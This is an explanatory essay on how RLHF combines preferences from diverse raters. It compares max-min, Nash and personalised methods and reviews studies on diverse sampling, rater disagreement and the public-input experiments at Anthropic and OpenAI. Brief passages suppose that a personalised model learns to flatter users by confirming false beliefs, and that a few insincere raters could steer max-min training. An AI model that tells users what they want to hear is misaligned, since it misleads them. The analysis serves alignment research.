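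Group Robust Preference Optimization, which Ramesh and others proposed in 2024, needs neither reward models nor a separate policy for each group. It uses raters' group labels to train one policy with the DPO loss, giving more weight to the groups whose choices the policy currently predicts worst. The loss depends only on the gap between two responses' implicit rewards, so no group needs a zero point. But a group's loss can also be high because its choices are noisy. The average loss for a group that picks its favourite 90% of the time can fall to 0.33, while for a group that clicks at random it can't fall below 0.69 (own arithmetic). The method could therefore give much of its weight to people who have no preference to learn.

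*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) also adapts DPO to a worst case, but its method guards against shifts between the preferences in the training data and those of later users. This suits a developer who expects preferences to vary by region or change over time.

### What each aim costs

All these methods protect whichever group is doing worst by some measure. Other methods make different assumptions about how the policy should serve its users. The table shows each one applied to the example in which 80% of users usually prefer A and 20% usually prefer B. The last column gives the share of users who receive their group's favourite (my arithmetic, ignoring the KL penalty).

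| Aim | What training optimises | Data it needs | Who loses | Users served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average welfare | Mean reward over all users | Several choices per rater | Groups whose losses others' gains outweigh | 80% |
| Worst-off group | The lowest group's reward | Groups, and scores with a common zero | The majority, where groups conflict | 50% |
| Least regret | The largest shortfall, made as small as possible | Groups, and gaps on a common scale | Groups that do badly under every policy | 50% |
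| Proportional representation | A match between responses and group sizes | Each group's share of the population | Small groups, most of the time | 68% |
| Nash learning | Success against any rival policy in pairwise votes | Pairwise choices, without rater identities | Minorities that lose the same votes repeatedly | 80% |
| Separate rewards per person | Each user's own predicted reward | Past choices from every user | New users, and people affected by someone else's answer | Nearly 100% |

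As noted earlier, anonymous comparisons can't reveal average welfare, so ordinary RLHF doesn't reliably maximize it, though it may seem to. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO has the same limitation. Knowing which choices came from the same person helps. In the 80/20 population, two choices between A-like and B-like responses agree 82% of the time if the same rater made both, and 62% of the time if different raters made them (own arithmetic). The difference measures how much raters disagree with one another, rather than how inconsistent each rater is.

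Proportional representation would match the groups' sizes, so the policy would produce A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. Wu and Bodhwani call this kind of goal distributional pluralism. In 2025, Kim and others proposed a method for it that estimates from pairwise choices how large each group could be. Preference matching, described earlier, would instead reproduce the 74% to 26% split of the choices themselves. A proportional policy never shuts a group out completely, but people in a 20% group get what they want only one time in five.

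Munos and others introduced Nash learning from human feedback in 2023. It looks for a policy whose responses are preferred in at least half of pairwise comparisons with any other policy's responses. Halpern and colleagues credit it with a guarantee about average welfare, so it gives small groups no special protection. In the running example, the pool prefers A 74% of the time, so the Nash policy always produces A. With the manuscript replies discussed earlier, it always picks the blunt one, which 60% prefer to either alternative and the other 40% rank last.

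Maximising average welfare and Nash learning lead to different responses in the Pell Grant example. A Nash policy would leave the grant out, while a policy that maximised average welfare would mention it if the developer could learn how much the grant matters to the students who need it.

Personalised methods give up the single shared policy. Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and others proposed in 2024, infers hidden variables that describe each user. *Distortion of AI Alignment* cites an approach of this kind as a way to make language models steerable. PAL, which Chen and others introduced the same year, places each user among a few shared prototypes, much as SharedRep-RLHF does with groups. In the running example, a handful of past choices would sort nearly all users correctly, so nearly everyone can get their favourite. But real tastes vary by topic, and a user who has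 only asked about cooking has revealed little about how they want medical advice.

### Should a very small group steer everyone's model?

Suppose the opposed minority makes up 1% of users instead of 20%. A policy that always produces A gives 99% of users their favourite, while the max-min policy does so for only 50%. For each minority user who gains, 99 others lose. Someone who thinks every user counts equally will find that hard to accept.

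One reply is that counting heads ignores how much each person stands to lose, as in the Pell Grant example. Another is that the same people may lose every time. A user who is in the minority on most questions gets little comfort from the fairness of each vote. How much the majority loses also depends on how far the groups' preferences conflict. Where those preferences are compatible, as with the film reviews, max-min training protects the minority with little loss to anyone.

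These replies are strongest when the group is real and its preferences are well known. Max-min RLHF usually has to infer groups from choices, and a few raters who deliberately picked the worse response would look like a very coherent group. They would be the worst-off group whenever the policy gave good answers, so training would switch to their reward model. If their scores were the exact opposite of everyone else's, the policy would end up giving bad answers half the time. If training instead averaged everyone's rewards and these raters were 1% of the total, they would reduce the advantage of good answers by 2% (own arithmetic).

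The preferences of very small groups are also hard to measure, even when their members answer sincerely. Wu and Bodhwani warn that dividing a population more finely leaves fewer respondents in each group. A percentage near 50 estimated from ten people has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so a developer could end up protecting an apparent preference that is mostly sampling error.

A reasonable compromise is to maximise average reward while guaranteeing every group a minimum. A group could block a policy that treats it very badly, but once it reached the minimum, it couldn't keep moving the policy towards the one it likes best. Someone would still have to choose the minimum, and comparing it across groups would again require a common zero for their rewards.

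### Should some preferences be left out?

The contrarian raters are an easy case, because nobody thinks a model should give them bad answers. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should also exclude some preferences that are sincere and widespread. They propose a floor that requires AI systems to pursue competence within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above that floor, they argue, a system should adapt to its users. It can follow local conventions of language and formality, and give different advice to people who differ over, say, economic growth and conservation.

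They mainly argue that faithful representation would reproduce values that most AI companies publicly reject. They cite estimates that about 30% of adults worldwide believe a child needs physical punishment to be raised properly, and surveys in which 68% of Europeans agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. They add that a system that encoded every group's typical view of gender roles or outsiders would offer a selection of biases.

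The dispute matters especially for max-min training. A 2% group that wants dishonest answers has very little influence under averaging, but under max-min RLHF it could control the updates for as long as the policy's answers did not satisfy it.

Kazeev and Phan consider the objection that their floor is itself a product of one culture. They concede that any defence of it comes from some tradition, but reply that each of its requirements can be tested against something other than popularity. The accuracy of a statement can be checked against the facts, and the competence of advice against its outcomes. They argue that views on gender roles, by contrast, have no such external test.

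This reply works well for facts but less well for morals. Kazeev and Phan count a value among the legitimate differences if no external benchmark settles it and a system can respect it without breaking the floor. Many views on gender roles or same-sex relationships seem to pass this test, yet Kazeev and Phan give such views as examples of what a system shouldn't adopt. Appealing to lawfulness doesn't help much, since they also report that 67 countries criminalise consensual same-sex activity. They define the rule of law as predictable, impartial rules, which doesn't require obedience to every statute, but it doesn't rule out an unjust law that a state applies predictably. Excluding these views seems to require a further moral principle, such as equal rights, which a developer would have to defend openly.

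Others object that developers have no democratic mandate to overrule what people want. Kazeev and Phan answer that majorities have often endorsed discrimination, and that "aggregate preference" in practice means the preferences of whichever annotators were hired. The second point is fair, given how few people rated the data for InstructGPT, but it also supports asking more people. Kazeev and Phan's proposal to publish each version of the floor, with reasons that affected communities can challenge, would meet part of the objection.

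A developer can limit the damage of a wrong decision by excluding responses instead of people. Someone who wants a model to confirm a false claim about vaccines may have reasonable preferences about tone, length and level of detail. Removing all of that person's ratings would discard those preferences too. Training could instead rule out the false answer and still use the person's choices between accurate answers.

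### Does personalisation avoid the conflict?

Personalisation largely avoids this trade-off between groups where people differ in taste. A model can give short answers to users who prefer them and long answers to others, so there is no reason to settle for medium-length answers that suit neither. Kazeev and Phan go further and treat some adaptation to the user as part of competence. Career advice that assumes an individualist outlook can be bad advice for someone whose plans depend on their family.

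Personalisation is harder to justify for beliefs. Suppose half of all users believe a false claim and half don't, and each picks the response that agrees with them 70% of the time. In the pooled data these choices cancel out, so a single reward model learns no reward gap between the true and false responses. A separate reward model for each user learns a gap of 0.85 in favour of the response that user agrees with. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference policy that gives both responses equal probability, the personalised policy then agrees with each user more than 99.9% of the time (own arithmetic), which removes the conflict between users but almost always gives half of them the false response.

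Pooling isn't a full defence against this, because a single reward model can learn sycophancy too, but pooled raters at least disagree with one another about some of the claims. Kazeev and Phan argue that the underlying problem is learning from approval at all. They discuss one improvement, which is to ask users what they would want if one of their beliefs turned out to be false, but they consider it only a partial one.

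Defenders of personalisation can answer that users who ask for blunt criticism should get it, and that a system that learned this preference would flatter them less than a shared model does. This is true if the system learns from what users say they want. A model that learns only from clicks may never learn that a user wanted criticism, because criticism is unpleasant to read at the time.

On contested questions, a model can also present several views in one answer, which Wu and Bodhwani call Overton pluralism. Asked whether a city should expand car-free streets, it would set out the main positions people hold without adopting the user's. This keeps users in contact with views they don't share. It suits arguments better than matters of style, since a reply can't be both blunt and gentle. People who wanted a straight answer may also find it evasive, and the developer still has to decide which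 views to include. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish this aim from personalisation because predicting one person's preferences accurately doesn't show that a system represents the disagreement among everyone else.

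## Does more diverse feedback produce better-aligned models?

Max-min RLHF and competing methods change how training combines people's choices. Developers can also keep the training method and change the data, by recruiting different raters, showing them more varied responses, or recording how they disagreed. So far, showing raters more varied responses has produced the clearest gain. Recruiting different raters has made a smaller measured difference, and developers often lose some of it when they merge the ratings into one label or one set of rules.

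### People's values vary more than models' responses

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the preferences of 15,000 people with the responses of 21 language models. The researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations, and chose among four responses to each. Three responses differed along one dimension of values, with one at each end and one balanced between them. The fourth was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

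The analysis used two dimensions that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel derived from a worldwide survey of values. One contrasts secular and rational values with traditional and religious ones. The other contrasts self-expression with survival, meaning economic and physical security. For the first dimension, the researchers averaged each participant's scores across choices, giving 1 for a secular choice, 0.5 for a balanced one and 0 for a traditional one. They scored the second dimension the same way.

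Most people's averages lay near the middle, but in every country a substantial share of people held each of the four combinations of values. When the models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their averages were secular and self-expressive. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring models. The models leaned less strongly towards secular and self-expressive values in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some shifted towards traditional and survival values.

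Some of the spread among people is probably noise. Each participant saw only about seven prompts per dimension, and the average for someone choosing at random among the three prepared responses would vary by about ±0.15 (own arithmetic). Random choices alone would put some people in every quarter. Each model's average covered all the prompts, so chance affected it less. But noise can't explain why the models' averages all lay to one side of the human average.

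### Why similar responses hide disagreement

Raters can't express their different preferences when the candidate replies are too similar. If a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss" and all four candidate replies are secular, raters who would have preferred one that draws on their faith can't show it.

Developers usually sample candidate responses independently from the same model. In Zhang and Milli's tests, a set of four independent responses included one expressing traditional values only 15% of the time on average, and one expressing survival values 30% of the time. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token, didn't reliably help, because different wording can express the same values. If the chance were the same for every prompt, 15% would mean that about 4% of single responses expressed traditional values, and a developer would need about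 23 independent responses for a 60% chance of including one (own arithmetic).

Negatively correlated sampling reached 60% with only four responses. In this method, including one kind of response in a set makes similar ones less likely. The researchers achieved this by asking one model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a survival response rose to 53%, although the request named none of the values in the analysis. Raters still can't choose a view that the model leaves out when asked for diversity.

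### What training on varied responses gained

Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested the effect on training by building three datasets from the PRISM prompts. The first used independent responses from Llama 3.3 70B, the second used PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and the third used negatively correlated responses from Llama alone. In all three, a GPT-4o judge picked whichever of two responses better expressed a chosen value, such as tradition. The researchers then trained two Llama models on these labels by supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a reinforcement learning method called GRPO.

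With independent responses, the trained models expressed the chosen value better than the original models only about half the time, even when the responses came from 21 models. With negatively correlated responses, they did so around 70–90% of the time. Secular and self-expressive values also became easier to learn. When every candidate response is already secular, comparisons contain little information about what makes a response more or less secular.

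The same judge labelled all three datasets, so the improvement came from the responses and not from new raters. But the judge also scored the trained models, and on a small hand-labelled test it was right 86% of the time on secular and traditional values and 78% on the other dimension. The win rates therefore show that the models could learn the judge's criterion, not that people with traditional values liked the results. Each model also learned a single value, so the test involved no conflict between groups.

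The researchers used the same sampling method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Because the dataset records who made each choice, it suits methods that infer groups or personalise responses. Annotators explained their choice in 44% of comparisons, which could help a developer distinguish differences in values from misreadings.

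### Tuning models on different groups' ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied the raters instead. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five responses on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. The prompts were all about gender, and the responses came from a model without safety filtering. About three people rated each of the 1,761 responses.

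Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. For emotional awareness, conservatives' ratings were about 27% higher than liberals', and Black participants' ratings were 44% higher than White participants'. These percentages come from a statistical model of ordered ratings, which normally estimates changes in odds. If half of women rated a response at or above some level of toxicity, 18% lower odds would mean that about 45% of men did (own arithmetic).

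The researchers then used DPO to tune seven language models on equal amounts of data from each group, and GPT-4o-mini scored the results. Models tuned on women's ratings were 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those tuned on men's. Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher on emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives', and models tuned on White participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those tuned on Black participants'. Tuning on everyone's ratings reduced toxicity by about 24 points, roughly seven times the difference between the models tuned on women's and men's ratings.

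These differences don't show that one group's ratings produced better-aligned models, because GPT-4o-mini judged every response by a single standard. A model tuned on conservatives' ratings could match what conservatives consider emotionally aware and still score lower by that standard. Having each group compare the models would have been a better test.

People within each group also disagreed a lot. Their agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Adding more conservatives or more women would therefore add a range of views, and a single label for each group would hide much of that range.

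### Keeping or discarding disagreement

Ali and colleagues also combined the same toxicity ratings in five ways and trained models on the results. The table shows the change in toxicity compared with an untuned model.

| Ratings used for each response | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average, rounded to the nearest level | −0.229 |
| The majority vote | −0.158 |
| The first rater's rating | −0.146 |
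| Only ratings that were unanimous | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and they conclude that disagreement is information and not just noise. But the amount of data may explain part of the difference. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the 1,761 responses, so requiring unanimity would leave only about 260.

Averaging is a more useful comparison because, like majority voting, it leaves one label for each response, yet it worked nearly as well as keeping every rating. If three people rate a response 2, 2 and 5 for toxicity, the majority vote is 2 and the average is 3, so the average retains part of the third person's objection. Neither label records who objected, so the result supports keeping the strength of people's judgements more than it supports representing any particular minority.

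Simplifying the scale had a smaller effect. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with the five-point ratings, by 0.225 when the researchers reduced the same ratings to three levels, and by 0.198 with two levels. The two-level version also left out neutral ratings, so it had less data. This is some evidence against reducing ratings to binary labels, although Meta's Llama 3 team had found little benefit in using the strength of preferences.

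### How many people should judge each item?

Researchers who test models commonly collect one to five ratings per item, but *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) reports that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten. It describes a study by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, which *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) sets out in full. The study is about evaluation, specifically how many ratings a researcher needs to tell reliably which of two models is closer to people's judgements.

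The researchers simulated ratings using patterns from real datasets on toxicity, offensiveness, chatbot safety and tweets about jobs. For each item, model A's answers followed the same distribution as people's, while model B's followed a distorted version of it. The researchers divided budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings between items and raters in different ways, then checked whether a significance test detected that A was better.

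The best way to divide ratings between more items and more raters per item depended on the measure. Covering more items generally helped more when the measure was only whether a model matched the majority's answer, while adding raters per item helped more when the measure compared the full spread of answers. For every dataset, a total of 1,000 ratings or fewer was enough on at least one measure, and the smallest sufficient total almost always involved more than ten raters per item.

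If 70% of the public would call a comment toxic, the share of raters who call it toxic has a standard error of about 20 percentage points with five raters and about 10 points with 20. A budget of 1,000 ratings covers 200 comments with five raters each, or 50 comments with 20 each (own arithmetic).

Ten raters isn't a universal threshold. The simulated models also gave one answer for each rater, so some of the benefit of larger panels may come from sampling the models more often. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that the best number of raters rises when the simulation accounts for each rater's behaviour across items. On one measure, it rose from 40 to 100 for chatbot safety data and from 9 to 20 for toxicity data. A harsh rater tends to be harsh about every item, so adding items doesn't average out the harshness.

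These numbers don't apply directly to training, because a reward model can learn how raters split from single ratings on many similar pairs. With a limited budget, it may be sensible to collect training ratings on many prompts and reserve a smaller set, with at least ten raters per prompt, to test calibration. The prompts with many annotators in Community Alignment would suit this test.

### Choosing whom to ask next

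A developer can also save money by having a language model predict most of the choices people would make and asking people only about the rest. The predictions are less accurate for some people than for others, so the developer has to decide whose predicted choices to correct. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for deciding this.

A small language model reads a person's profile and predicts that person's choice in each comparison. Three other models make their own predictions, which provide an estimate $s$ of the small model's squared error. Person $i$'s label quality, $U_i$, is 1 minus the average error over that person's $M$ comparisons, and any comparison the person has actually answered counts as having no error. The value of asking the person about one more comparison is approximately

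$$\frac{s}{M}\times w_i\times (U_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho-1}.$$

The developer sets the weight $w_i$ higher for people who are especially important to the application, and lowers $\rho$ to favour people whose labels are currently poor. With the constant $\varepsilon$ at 0.5, as in the experiments, and $\rho=-5$, the same improvement counts 59% more for someone whose label quality is 0.75 than for someone at 0.85 (own arithmetic). The method picks the most valuable question, updates that person's label quality and repeats until the budget runs out. With a sufficiently negative $\rho$, it becomes a max-min rule that prioritises the person with the least accurate labels instead of the group with the lowest reward.

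In the main test, people's labels covered 20% of the comparisons and predicted labels covered the rest. The test measured how well policies trained by DPO predicted choices in new comparisons. The method recovered 75–86% of the average improvement that came from replacing every predicted label with a true one, while the best rival method recovered 50–59%. The two methods differed by only 0.30 to 0.52 percentage points, so using all the true labels would probably have improved the result by between one and three points (own arithmetic).

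The welfare priorities strongly affected the labels but barely affected the trained policies. With $\rho=1$, doubling a chosen group's weight raised its label quality by 9 to 10 points. In the two collections where the researchers varied the priorities before training, the policies' scores changed by at most 0.13 points. The method's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from finding inaccurate predictions, not from deciding whose inaccuracies matter most.

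The people in the training test were also synthetic. Their profiles and preferences came from an existing dataset, and the researchers simulated each request for feedback by revealing a stored label. Thirteen human raters judged some of the finished responses, but they assessed how well a response suited a described character rather than the raters themselves. Real people may tire, decline to answer or change their minds, particularly if the method keeps asking the people whose choices are hardest to predict.

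### Public input at Anthropic

Laboratories have also asked the public to help write the rules for AI feedback. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes an experiment with about 1,000 Americans, run with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. Participants used Polis, a website that groups people by how they vote, to vote on proposed rules for a chatbot or add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

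The organisers removed unsuitable and duplicate statements and kept those with enough support in both opinion groups Polis found. According to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023), this produced 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's own constitution. The two lists shared about half their ideas. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities.

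Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution. The two models performed equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less stereotyping on all nine social dimensions of the BBQ test, a difference that Anthropic calls "clear but small". The public constitution's principle on accessibility may explain why the improvement was particularly large for disability. Anthropic's own staff could have added that principle, so the result shows that the public supplied a useful idea, but not that a representative sample was needed to find it.

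The public constitution didn't make the model's opinions more representative. Both models answered survey questions more like liberals than conservatives, and the public model's answers generally resembled Americans' answers less than the other model's did. That isn't necessarily a failure, since participants had said how an AI should behave, not that it should share their opinions.

The process also removed the main disagreement before training began. Some participants wanted the AI to put the common good before individual rights, and others wanted the reverse. Neither statement had enough support in both groups, so the constitution included neither. Anthropic trained both models on the same prompts and later said this was probably a mistake, because some of the public principles may not have been relevant to those prompts. The experiment produced a research model, while Claude at the time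 relied on a constitution that Anthropic employees had curated.

### Public input at OpenAI

OpenAI used public input to revise its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of several prompts on sensitive subjects. One response came from GPT-4o, and OpenAI generated the other three to cover different opinions about the best answer, which serves the same purpose as negatively correlated sampling.

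A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and on average people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is hard to interpret because the model had been trained on data about human preferences, so its rankings could have matched participants' for that reason, even where the Model Spec was vague.

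Researchers and a reasoning model each turned the disagreements into proposals for new wording. OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected others for reasons of principle or feasibility. The study led directly to changes in the written rules, but it didn't measure whether models trained on the new rules behaved differently. OpenAI also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms OpenAI is investing in.

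This first round looked for preferences that participants shared, and OpenAI left disagreement between participants for later research. An average agreement of 80% could mean that everyone disagreed with the rules one time in five, or that a fifth of participants disagreed nearly every time. A single set of default rules would suit the first population much better than the second.

### When varied data meet a single reward model

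Reward models can learn how people's preferences differ when raters compare varied responses, but pooling the raters' labels can still leave a minority worse off. Suppose a model gives grieving users a spiritual reply 4% of the time and a secular one otherwise. If raters almost never see the two side by side, preference training is unlikely to change that share much. Negatively correlated sampling makes the responses to a prompt differ more from each other, so raters see both kinds.

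If 60% of raters then choose the spiritual reply, a single reward model with $\beta=0.1$ raises its share from 4% to 71%. This is an improvement, because the old data did not show what most people wanted. If only 40% choose it, the same training lowers its share to less than 0.1% (own arithmetic), so the people who wanted it receive it less often than before. More raters would make the 40% estimate more precise but would not change this result. If the developer had recorded who chose which reply, the same comparisons could instead train a model to give each user the kind of comfort they prefer.
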